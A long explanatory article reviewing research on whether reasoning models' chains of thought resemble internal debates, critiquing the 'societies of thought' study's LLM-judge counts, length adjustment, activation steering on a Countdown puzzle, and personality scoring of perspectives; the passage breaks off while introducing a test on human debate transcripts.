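# Do reasoning models debate with themselves, and does the debate make them more accurate?

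## What does it mean to say that a reasoning model debates with itself?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It can run to thousands of words and, unlike a textbook solution, often includes questions followed by answers, changes of approach, and remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right" after a line of algebra. A reader who didn't know where such a passage came from might guess that two or three people had written it.

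In January 2026, five researchers at Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute named this pattern a society of thought in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). They argued that enhanced reasoning "emerges not from extended computation alone", that is, not just from writing more, but from "the implicit simulation of complex, multi-agent-like interactions". Their claim is broad, because developers now train all major general-purpose models with some method meant to improve their reasoning, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* noted.

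Kim and colleagues connect the idea to older theories of the mind. In *Society of Mind* (1987), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described intelligence as something that emerges when many simple agents interact. Kim and colleagues cite the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin and the American social theorists Charles Horton Cooley and George Herbert Mead for the view that thinking is inner speech, in which people carry on in their own heads the kind of exchange they have with others. They also draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. A reasoning trace consists of sentences, as inner speech does, so on its face it has more in common with Bakhtin's picture than with Minsky's, in which the agents are parts of a mechanism and need not exchange sentences at all.

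### How a model comes to write out its working

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, from which it learns to predict how text continues. This produces a base model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that usually follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that its output comes to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalised ones less likely.

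Developers use both methods to make an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests but has had no special training to reason at length. Such a model can still write out steps if prompted, which is how Kim and colleagues got traces from theirs to compare. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the usual difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" at once and then finds a justification for each line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares how well they fit, and settles on the coffee bean.

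The extra training that produces the second kind of behaviour is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of it: DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a base model and applied reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning beforehand. A template instructed the model, R1-Zero, to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, and ignored what the reasoning contained. Training scored each attempt against the others in its group:

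A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward and A, the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format and four reach the right answer. If a right answer earns one point, those four get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. The whole text of an attempt shares its score. A habit that merely tends to turn up in successful attempts therefore gets a push as well, at least for a while, even if it did nothing to produce the success.

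During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its traces grew longer, although the training did not reward length. At one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, which DeepSeek-AI called an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how DeepSeek's models reason, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is going back over something it has written.

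### One puzzle, three attempts

Many experiments on this subject use Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver must combine a few given numbers to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number only once. Finding a solution requires search because no formula leads to it, but checking one takes seconds. For example, with 46, 54, 52 and 77 and a target of 75, one solution is (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 100 − 25 = 75. A solver who rules out negative intermediate results will miss this solution.

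Kim and colleagues show three attempts at this puzzle by DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason through distillation (fine-tuning on the outputs of a larger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1). In two of the attempts, the researchers changed the model's internal activity while it wrote, using a method explained below.

When the researchers left the model's internal activity alone, it wrote one short, declarative paragraph. It subtracted 46 from 77 to get 31, divided 54 by 2.5, multiplied 52 by 1.5 and subtracted 3, although 2.5, 1.5 and 3 were not among the puzzle's numbers. It presented the resulting expression, which equals 127.6, as a solution. When the researchers pushed the internal activity in one direction, the model's writing was just as declarative. It miscopied 52 as 54 and ended with an expression that it said equals 75 but actually equals 100.

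When they pushed it the other way, the trace began "Okay, so I have this problem" and went on for many paragraphs, a good share of which open with "Wait" or "Another idea". The model added up all four numbers and got 229, which was far too high. It found that 77 − 52 is 25 but couldn't find a 3 to multiply it by. Early on it dismissed 52 − 77 because a negative number seemed unlikely to help. Much later it returned to 52 − 77, added the resulting −25 to 46 + 54, checked the sum and gave the right answer.

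The objections may be why the lively trace did better, but that trace is also by far the longest of the three, and the model tried many more combinations in it. It also contains errors that no objection corrects, such as the claim that 46 × 52 is "even bigger" than 46 × 54. A single reasoning model wrote all three attempts, and it was declarative and wrong when left alone, so the example doesn't compare a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one. The example clearly illustrates the two styles, but evidence about their effect has to come from many puzzles and depends on exactly what the researchers altered.

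### Instruments for reading a trace and for changing it

Kim and colleagues collected six models' answers to 8,262 problems. This produced nearly 50,000 traces, too many for people to read closely, so they gave most of the reading to an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores other models' text. The judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, used written definitions to count four conversational behaviours in each trace: a question with its answer, a shift of perspective, a conflict of perspectives, and a reconciliation of conflicting views. It also counted four problem-solving habits, or cognitive behaviours: verifying a result, backtracking from a dead end, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

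In a separate task, the judge split each trace into perspectives. A perspective is a strand of text that the judge attributes to one speaker or viewpoint, which doesn't imply that a separate mind produced it. Some of the definitions are broad. For example, moving to a different approach counts as a shift of perspective, and people do that often when solving a crossword alone.

A judge sees only the text. To study what happens inside a model, researchers look at its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each word or piece of a word. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Certain directions in that space tend to be active when the text contains something recognisable, such as a programming term or an expression of frustration. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

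Features overlap in the raw numbers. To separate them, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of numbers from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at once (hence "sparse"). Kim and colleagues used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of the model. The features have no names at first, so researchers collect passages in which a feature is active and have a language model summarise what the passages have in common. A label such as "surprise" therefore describes where a feature is active, but not what it does in the model's computation.

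Steering uses such a direction to intervene. While the model writes, the researchers add the direction to its activations at every step:

h′ = h + s · d

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, and s is the strength, which may be negative. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a review on the forum LessWrong, explains the method with a well-known demonstration called Golden Gate Claude. The AI company Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. In the Countdown attempts above, d was the direction of a feature that tends to be active on exclamations like "Oh!" in conversation. The strength s was 0 for the untouched attempt, −10 for the other flat one, and +10 for the one full of "Wait".

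### Three claims inside one phrase

Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives", and their definition includes the purpose of the exchange, which is to widen the range of ideas and put them in competition. The definition combines three claims, one about the text, one about the process that produces it, and one about what the exchange achieves. Each can be true or false separately, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

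To say that a reasoning model debates with itself may mean only that the text of its trace resembles a conversation. Studying the text is enough to establish this. Human readers and LLM judges should agree on which conversational behaviours appear, and these behaviours should be more common in reasoning models than in comparable instruction-tuned models. The difference should remain when the traces are about equally long, because any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer text.

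A model has **distinct perspectives** if something inside it corresponds to the different speakers in its reasoning text. Counting the speakers can't show this, because a single novelist can write a quarrel between two characters. The evidence would have to come from the model's activations. If a judge assigns some passages to a "critic" and others to a "planner", the model itself has distinct perspectives when three conditions hold: the critic passages share an internal state that the planner passages lack, that state returns whenever the critic does, and altering it changes only the critic's contributions.

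The **causal contribution** claim is that the conversational structure makes correct answers more likely. A correlation between the two isn't enough to show this, because intensive training on checkable problems could produce both the accuracy and the conversational style. Testing the claim requires changing only the structure and measuring the effect on accuracy. This is difficult because a phrase like "Wait, that can't be right" usually comes with a check of the arithmetic. If an experimenter removes both and accuracy falls, the result shows that checking helps, but not that the conversational structure does.

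The resemblance could hold without either of the others, because DeepSeek-AI deliberately trained some of it into R1, its public model. The traces of R1-Zero were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI had human annotators rewrite a set of traces in "a more natural, human conversational style". A language model then rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. The company fine-tuned on thousands of these examples before the main reinforcement learning began. It did this mainly to improve the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1 favours "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no first-person pronoun. DeepSeek-AI warn that the vivid patterns in the traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust them more than they should.

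Kim and colleagues analysed traces from two reasoning models, one of which was R1-0528, a later release of R1 that may well have inherited the style. Their conclusion that social reasoning emerges through reinforcement learning "rather than through explicit human supervision or fine-tuning" is therefore hard to accept for R1. It is better supported for models trained without the rewriting. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning and still came to write "wait" more often, and Kim and colleagues report that conversational behaviours also increased in a small base model that they trained themselves. So the annotators can't be the whole explanation. But even these models had learned to write from human text, in which people argue a lot.

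The structure could also help without any distinct perspectives behind it. A language model produces each word based on everything already written, including its own output, so writing "Wait" changes what is likely to follow. A model that had learned only this verbal habit might make a second attempt more often and get more answers right, without an internal critic. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* lists this kind of learned speech pattern as one of several readings that fit the findings. Another is that the model internally represents reasoners with different roles. A third is that it combines competing hypotheses and strategies into a single stream of text, which happens to look like talk between different people.

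Some commentary on the paper conflates these readings. The newsletter Import AI (2026) concluded from the paper's findings and other recent work that language models are "becoming alive", in the sense that solving hard problems requires them to simulate a world that includes "other minds". Kim and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they say their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is discourse among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of such discourse. Their abstract is bolder and describes debate among "internal cognitive perspectives", each with its own personality traits and expertise.

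## Do reasoning traces read like conversations?

The main evidence is Kim and colleagues' comparison of six models on 8,262 problems. More than half of the problems, 4,436, came from BigBench Hard, a collection of short logic and language puzzles. Another 1,145 were difficult mathematics problems, and 1,015 were graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The rest were murder mysteries and similar story problems (MUSR), tests of following exact instructions (IFEval) and specialist questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro). An average over all the problems is therefore weighted towards short puzzles, some as easy as counting objects.

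Two of the six were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (the 0528 release) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. R1 shares a base model of 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B shares one of 32 billion with the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B. The models in each pair have the same size and pre-training, so any difference between them should come from later training. The remaining two, Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, help show whether size matters.

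The instruction-tuned models were prompted to reason step by step between a pair of markers, which makes the comparison possible but imperfect. They were trained to write for a user, so they may well produce a tidy explanation even inside the markers, whereas a reasoning model's trace is closer to rough notes. Some of the contrast could come from this difference in polish.

### Questions, objections and Bales's twelve roles

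For each trace the judge returned a whole number for each of the four conversational behaviours:

- **Question and answer:** the trace poses a question and later answers it, as in "How do we know? Well...". The definition also admits "Let's try X...? This gives us Y".
- **Perspective shift:** the trace moves to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict of perspectives:** the trace disagrees with or corrects something, as in "No, actually...".
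- **Reconciliation:** the trace combines conflicting views, as in "So perhaps both are true if...".

The judge also applied a scheme that the social psychologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for observers of small groups. It sorts contributions to a discussion into twelve socio-emotional roles, which Kim and colleagues combined into four groups. The first group is asking for information, opinions or suggestions, and the second is giving them ("let us..." gives a suggestion). The positive group contains agreement, solidarity and the release of tension, for example through a joke. The negative group contains disagreement, antagonism and tension. Tension includes expressing uncertainty, so "I'm not sure about this step" counts as negative even if nothing in the text sounds upset.

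One of the annotated examples is a request to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". R1 generates a version, then objects that it "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". It rejects another attempt with "Wait, that's not a word", and chooses "hurled" over "cast" because "cast" is less forceful. V3's trace contains suggestions but hardly any such criticism. On a chemistry problem about the number of distinct hydrogen atoms in a molecule, V3 never corrects itself and ends with the wrong answer, "8 is a reasonable estimate".

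### Why trace length matters

Reasoning models write much longer traces, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given behaviour. Suppose each 100-word stretch has an independent 5% chance of containing some behaviour, whichever model wrote it. A 300-word trace then contains it with probability 1 − 0.95³, about 14%, and a 3,000-word trace with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, about 79%. Comparing the share of traces that contain the behaviour would therefore show a large difference between models that produce it at the same rate per word.

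Kim and colleagues recorded whether a behaviour appeared more than once, which makes the problem worse. If each 100-word block contains the behaviour at most once, the chance of two or more is 0.7% in the short trace and 45% in the long one. To separate the model from the length they estimated this equation for each behaviour:

Y_ij = Σ β_m · Model_m,ij + γ · log(Len_ij) + α + μ_i + ε_ij

Y_ij is 1 if trace j on problem i shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. Model_m,ij is 1 if model m generated the trace. The main estimate is β_m, the difference in probability between model m and a reference model, so 0.345 means 34.5 percentage points. Len_ij is the number of words in the trace, and γ is how much the probability changes with length. μ_i is a separate constant for each problem, which accounts for anything about the problem that makes all the models' traces more conversational,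 so β_m compares models on the same problem. α is the baseline, and ε_ij is the unexplained variation.

The adjustment is sensible but rough, because it assumes that the probability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of length. In the invented example, the chance of two or more occurrences goes from 0.7% at 300 words to 9% at 1,000 and 45% at 3,000, although the two increases in length are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale. If instruction-tuned traces are mostly short and reasoning traces mostly long, β can include part of the effect of length. The adjustment may also remove part of a real difference, because an objection often leads to more text, and some of the extra length may therefore result from the conversational behaviour.

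### What the counts show

The table gives the adjusted differences in percentage points, followed by the raw average number of occurrences per trace. For each Bales group, the average is the sum of the averages for its three roles.

| | R1 over V3, adjusted | QwQ over Qwen-2.5, adjusted | R1 / V3, average count | QwQ / Qwen-2.5, average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 | 6.74 / 3.07 | 6.68 / 2.35 |
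| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 | 3.47 / 1.09 | 5.41 / 0.79 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 | 3.19 / 1.50 | 5.27 / 0.97 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 | 1.97 / 0.61 | 2.52 / 0.41 |
| Asking | +18.9 | +20.0 | 3.35 / 0.01 | 3.02 / 0.01 |
| Giving | −0.9 | −0.8 | 57.96 / 14.64 | 60.94 / 12.26 |
| Positive roles | +27.8 | +31.2 | 4.09 / 0.21 | 3.86 / 0.05 |
| Negative roles | +16.2 | +45.0 | 6.38 / 0.64 | 12.74 / 0.19 |

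Nearly all of these differences are far too large to be chance. The exception is R1's result for conflict. R1 averages about twice as many conflicts per trace as V3, but with length held constant, it is not significantly more likely to show conflict repeatedly (+1.2 points, 95% confidence interval −0.3 to +2.7, p = 0.127). QwQ-32B shows the full pattern, including conflict. Kim and colleagues report R1's conflict result only in their supplement, while their main text lists its advantages in question and answer, perspective shifts and reconciliation. The omission matters because conflict is the behaviour closest to what people ordinarily mean by debate, and R1 is the study's leading example.

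The raw averages are a reason for some caution about the other behaviours too. R1's traces contain about four times as many instances of giving information, opinions or suggestions as V3's, a crude measure of how much more content they have. Question-and-answer sequences and conflicts only double, while perspective shifts and reconciliations roughly triple. Relative to ordinary content, then, R1's traces are no denser in any of the four behaviours. QwQ's shifts, conflicts and reconciliations increase five- to sevenfold, while its instances of giving information, opinions or suggestions increase fivefold, so the density is similar or slightly higher. A judge may undercount events in a very long text, which weakens this comparison. Still, it suggests that the large coefficients for the four behaviours depend a good deal on the "more than once" threshold and on how the equation handles length.

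The Bales results are harder to explain by length. V3's output contains almost no requests of any kind, while R1's contains more than three per trace. Agreement, in remarks like "Yes, that makes sense", is also about 20 times as common in R1's output as in V3's. These are the strongest signs of a conversational style in the data, because asking and agreeing normally require someone else.

But the traces lack the social side of a discussion, with practically no mutual support or hostility. Solidarity and antagonism both average 0.00 per trace in the two reasoning models. The traces do contain a lot of hesitation and some disagreement. Tension makes up 60% of the negative group in R1 and 76% in QwQ, and in mathematical working it presumably means doubt.

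Kim and colleagues also measured whether paired roles occur in the same trace, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of traces with both roles by the number with at least one. For asking for and giving information, the index is higher in the reasoning models, by 0.222 for R1 and 0.284 for QwQ. Because nearly every trace gives information, the index adds little beyond how many traces ask for it.

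Model size doesn't seem to affect the number of question-and-answer sequences much. The Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, average 2 to 3 per trace, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter V3. The 8-billion-parameter model's counts have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 18, so a few of its traces must contain very many sequences, perhaps because a small model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase.

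### More conversation on harder problems

R1's conversational behaviours were more common on harder problems, as were most of the Bales roles. If the conversational style were a fixed manner of writing, it should appear about equally on easy and hard problems. Kim and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 7, and also counted how many of the four instruction-tuned models got it wrong. The two measures agree moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.53, and the pattern appeared on both.

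At one extreme, traces on GPQA's main set, which the judge rated 5.50, average 6.9 perspective shifts and 6.0 conflicts. At the other, traces on Boolean expressions, which the judge rated 1.17, average 1.5 shifts and 0.5 conflicts. These problems involve only working out whether a combination of "true" and "false" is true.

The relationship between difficulty and dialogue is looser for the other tasks. Kim and colleagues name basic logical deduction as a task with minimal dialogue, but in their table it averages 3.8 shifts and 3.1 conflicts per trace, despite having the lowest difficulty rating (1.08). Detecting logical fallacies, rated 4.15, produces fewer conflicts (2.1). These averages also aren't adjusted for length, and models tend to write more about harder problems. They show that the amount of conversational text varies with the task, but not that a larger share of the sentences becomes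 conversational.

### How reliable are the labels?

Kim and colleagues checked the judge against a second language model, GPT-5.2, and one human rater. They report intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two raters' counts rise and fall together across traces. A value of 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means none.

| | Gemini and GPT-5.2 | Gemini and the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.86 | 0.63 |
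| Perspective shift | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Reconciliation | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The two language models' labels agree with each other more than Gemini's agree with the person's, which could mean that the models share some labelling tendencies. The sample was small, with 30 traces on general problems and 50 from a 3-billion-parameter model during training. That training capped responses at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so most of the traces checked were much shorter than a long R1 trace.

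Two raters can also get a high correlation here even if they often disagree about which sentences are conflicts. Long traces contain more of everything, so both raters will count more conflicts in them than in short ones. The version of the statistic used also ignores a constant difference between the raters' counts. If the human had found two fewer conflicts than Gemini in every trace, the correlation would not change, although more traces would fall below the "more than once" threshold.

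The judge found about three question-and-answer sequences in the average V3 trace, but almost no instances of asking when it applied Bales's scheme to the same traces. Part of the reason may be that rhetorical questions don't request anything from anyone. The broad definition of a question-and-answer sequence probably also contributes, since it includes "Let's try X" followed by a result, which is a common way to write out an ordinary calculation. A high count of these sequences is therefore weak evidence that a trace contains anything like an exchange.

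### Is "conflict" another name for self-correction?

Other researchers label very similar sentences without mentioning conversation. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason towards the best explanation, tells its judge to count "Wait, that's wrong" as backtracking, or self-correction, while the judge used by Kim and colleagues counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, define backtracking as "local reconsideration, retraction, or re-derivation", which would cover many conflicts and some shifts.

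The overlap also appears within the study. Kim and colleagues treat backtracking as a separate cognitive behaviour, but one of their examples, "We need to try a different sequence", also fits their definition of a perspective shift, a move to a different approach.

Even so, the labels aren't simply synonyms. In the annotated chemistry trace, the judge scored the sentence "But with two equivalents, likely two additions" as one perspective shift and one conflict, with no backtracking. The sentence takes up a detail of the problem without retracting an earlier claim or abandoning a path. So "conflict" covers a good deal of self-correction, but also some sentences that merely begin with "But", for which the word is too strong.

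If reasoning traces are discussions, most of the interruptions in them check a detail rather than change the strategy. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, had a language model classify 1,294 backtracking moves in traces on GPQA problems. In 85.4% of them, the reasoning model re-checked a single calculation, fact or claim, and in another 12.8% it reopened a particular case. It abandoned its current strategy in only 1.6%. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves the term "Aha!" moment for the rare kind, in which a model drops its initial strategy and adopts a qualitatively different one that improves its performance. A perspective shift in the conversational scheme requires neither a new strategy nor any improvement.

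Much of the text that fits the conversational description also fits the self-correction description. The conversational description adds the idea that one stretch of text answers another as if from a different speaker. The four behaviour counts don't test for that, so they can't show which description is better.

### Evidence from other models

Later studies support the basic contrast, though they use other labels. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with seven models without reasoning training. All were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and about half could also process images. In 15,282 traces, a judge found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the others'. Hypothesis testing, which includes considering alternatives and so resembles a perspective shift, appeared in 22–52%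 of the reasoning models' responses and 4–18% of the others', and admissions of uncertainty in 25–85% and 4–28%.

These percentages aren't adjusted for length. But planning was about equally common in both groups on two text benchmarks, at 84–92%, so reasoning training did not increase every habit. The reliability check was larger than the earlier one. A manual check of 120 traces agreed with the judge on 95% of 720 yes-or-no decisions. Agreement between the judge and three other language models was lower. Among the four behaviours most important to the study's argument, it was weakest for hypothesis testing, at 0.51–0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some vaguer labels, such as self-awareness, scored even lower.

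Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, found a similar contrast between three reasoning models and one instruction-tuned model. A language model labelled each paragraph with one of eight roles, such as "planner", "explorer" or "verifier", drawn from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld's account of the stages of problem solving. "Explorer" paragraphs, which try out alternatives, were common in the middle of the reasoning models' traces and essentially absent from the instruction-tuned model's. The traces tended to open with "interpreter" paragraphs and close with "arbiter" ones. That order fits one person working through a problem at least as well as it fits a discussion.

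Lee and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on larger and more recent systems. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-3-Mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 as well as R1-0528 and QwQ-32B. They took the first three words of each sentence, kept the openings that recur across many traces and tasks, and used an algorithm to group them by meaning, rather than choosing a list of behaviours in advance. This produced seven groups, and every model used all seven. One group contains openings such as "wait, no", another "hmm" and "but the problem", and a third "alternatively, perhaps". Openings in the other four start a step, state facts, set out constraints or draw conclusions. Language models that saw only a description of each group and its typical openings assigned new passages to the right group 70–76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

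So the verbal habits that make traces read like conversations are not unique to R1 and QwQ. However, the study didn't compare reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, and the mix of habits varies between model families. Using the pattern of moves and the wording of a trace, a classifier correctly identified which of the 12 models wrote it 80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The amount of questioning or conflict in R1's traces is therefore a poor guide to the amount in traces from another company's model.

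*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a later essay from the society-of-thought researchers, still relies on evidence from R1 and QwQ-32B. It calls them "frontier" models, though both date from the first half of 2025. None of the later studies applies the four conversational labels or Bales's roles to a newer model, and none includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the current flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

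## Are there distinct perspectives behind the conversation?

Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning models write in several voices with different personalities and expertise, and that the same variety appears in a model's activations. Questions and objections in a trace aren't enough to show this, since one person checking their own arithmetic can produce them too. The evidence from the text comes from an LLM judge, so it depends heavily on what the researchers asked the judge to look for.

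### How the judge divides a trace

The judge, again Gemini-2.5-Pro, reads a complete trace and decides how many perspectives it contains. It fills in a personality questionnaire for each perspective and writes a short description of its expertise. It then goes through the trace from the beginning and marks each change of perspective by copying the first ten words of the new turn.

The instructions define a perspective as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role". The signs they list include corrections, words such as "but", "wait" and "actually", and moves from calculating to checking or from one subproblem to the next. The judge has to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. By this standard, a pupil who sets up a long division, carries it out and checks the result could count as three perspectives.

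These signs overlap heavily with the conversational behaviours. One set of instructions lists "No, actually" as an example of conflict, and the other lists "actually" as a cue for a new perspective. A model that writes more such sentences will almost automatically be counted as having more perspectives, so the number of perspectives is hardly independent evidence that the traces are conversations.

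The questionnaire is the BFI-10, a ten-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) and openness. The judge rates each statement on a five-point scale from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", answering as if it were the perspective being tested. Each trait score is the average of two ratings, one of them reverse-scored. Agreeableness, for example, averages the rating for "is generally trusting" with the reversed rating for "tends to find fault with others".

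Personality diversity is the standard deviation of the scores within one trace, which Kim and colleagues calculate separately for each trait:

P = √[(1/N) · Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²]

Here N is the number of perspectives, vᵢ is the score of perspective i on the trait, and v̄ is the average score. A trace with a single perspective gets 0.

For expertise, a small language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Descriptions with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Expertise diversity is

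E = √[(1/N) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, ē))]

where eᵢ is the arrow for perspective i and ē is the average arrow. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two identical descriptions give E = 0, and two completely unrelated ones, at right angles, give about 0.54.

### Five perspectives on one chemistry problem

The most detailed example is R1's trace on the chemistry problem about distinct hydrogen atoms, in which the judge found five perspectives. The last row of the table gives P, calculated from their scores.

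| Perspective | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: breaks the problem down, predicts each step | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Associative expert: recalls similar reactions | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Visualiser: tries to build and name the molecules | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Critical verifier: re-examines earlier assumptions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
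| Pragmatist: weighs the answer options and decides | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Diversity (P) | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

The visualiser, which struggles with a complicated structure, gets the maximum score for neuroticism. The verifier, which corrects what came before, gets the minimum for agreeableness. Each score accounts for most of the spread in its column.

The supplement prints more than 50 turns of this trace with the judge's labels. The judge assigned all ten turns that begin with "But" or "Actually" to the critical verifier, and turns that open with "I recall" or "Upon searching my memory" to the associative expert. So the judge doesn't divide the text at random, and most readers would probably recognise the five roles. One would expect this consistency if R1 had a recurring internal verifier, but also if the judge sorted turns by what they do, or even by their opening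 words.

A chemist working alone would also plan the synthesis, remember similar reactions, sketch the molecule, check the sketch and glance at the multiple-choice answers. The five descriptions differ much more in function than in field of knowledge, partly because the instructions combine "domain expertise and cognitive function". So in this trace, "expertise diversity" mostly measures how varied the steps are. V3's trace on the same problem has one perspective, so all its diversity scores are 0.

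The judge found even more perspectives, seven, in R1's attempt to rewrite the eight-word sentence about hatred and fire. They include a "creative ideator" that proposes wordings and a "semantic fidelity checker" that objects when a proposal adds something. A fault in the procedure made one long passage appear twice in the labelled trace, first divided among several perspectives and later as a single turn by one of them. Two sentences in the trace begin with the same ten words, so the program that looked up the start of the later turn probably found the earlier sentence instead. This kind of error affects which words are attributed to each perspective, but not the number of perspectives.

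### More perspectives, and more varied ones

Across all the problems, the judge found more perspectives in the reasoning models' traces than in the instruction-tuned models' traces. Kim and colleagues show the counts only in a chart, from which a reviewer estimated averages of about 2.9 for the reasoning models and 1.4 for the instruction-tuned ones. If 1.4 is right, at least 60% of the instruction-tuned traces had a single perspective.

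Kim and colleagues don't report a version of this difference that adjusts for length, so longer traces may explain part of it.

They do report adjusted differences in diversity, which hold the number of perspectives constant:

| | R1 over V3 | QwQ over Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |
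| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Expertise | +0.179 | +0.250 |

The largest increases are in neuroticism and agreeableness. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the perspectives disagree with and challenge one another. But a judge using this questionnaire has few other traits under which to record doubt and disagreement. A passage that corrects an earlier one scores lower on agreeableness because it finds fault, and a passage containing "I'm not sure" scores higher on neuroticism because it sounds nervous. The personality scores therefore largely repeat what the counts of Bales's roles had already shown, that reasoning models write more expressions of uncertainty and disagreement.

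The perspectives in reasoning models' traces are, however, more alike in conscientiousness than those in instruction-tuned models' traces. Kim and colleagues describe R1's perspectives as "surprisingly disciplined and hard-working". They also cite research finding that human teams do better when members vary in extraversion and neuroticism, and worse when they vary in conscientiousness.

The parallel is interesting, but the conscientiousness score comes from two statements, one about doing a thorough job and one about being lazy, and it's hard to imagine what a lazy passage in a long worked solution would look like. The chemistry trace doesn't fit the parallel either, because its pragmatist scores only 2.0 on conscientiousness, which makes that trait slightly more varied than agreeableness.

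Controlling for the number of perspectives is necessary, because a trace with only one has zero diversity by definition, but it may not be enough. Diversity jumps between one perspective and two, and it needn't rise much after that. If the regression assumes that diversity rises linearly with the number of perspectives, it can't fit this jump, and part of the jump is counted as a difference between the models. Comparing only traces with the same number of perspectives, for example exactly two, would avoid the problem. This error can't explain all the results, though, because it would raise the diversity estimates for all five personality traits, and diversity in conscientiousness fell.

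The prose descriptions of perspectives sometimes go further than the scores support. In a Countdown trace from a small model that Kim and colleagues trained, the judge found two perspectives. One tries out combinations of numbers, and the other comments on the lack of progress ("We are still not finding a solution"). The main text describes a thinker high in extraversion and associates the comments with neuroticism. But in the supplement, the two perspectives score 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5 for extraversion, and both score 2.0 for neuroticism.

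### A test on human debates

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 conversations, each with two to eight speakers, from Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates. They removed the speakers' names, joined the text into one block, and asked the judge to divide it as it would divide a trace.

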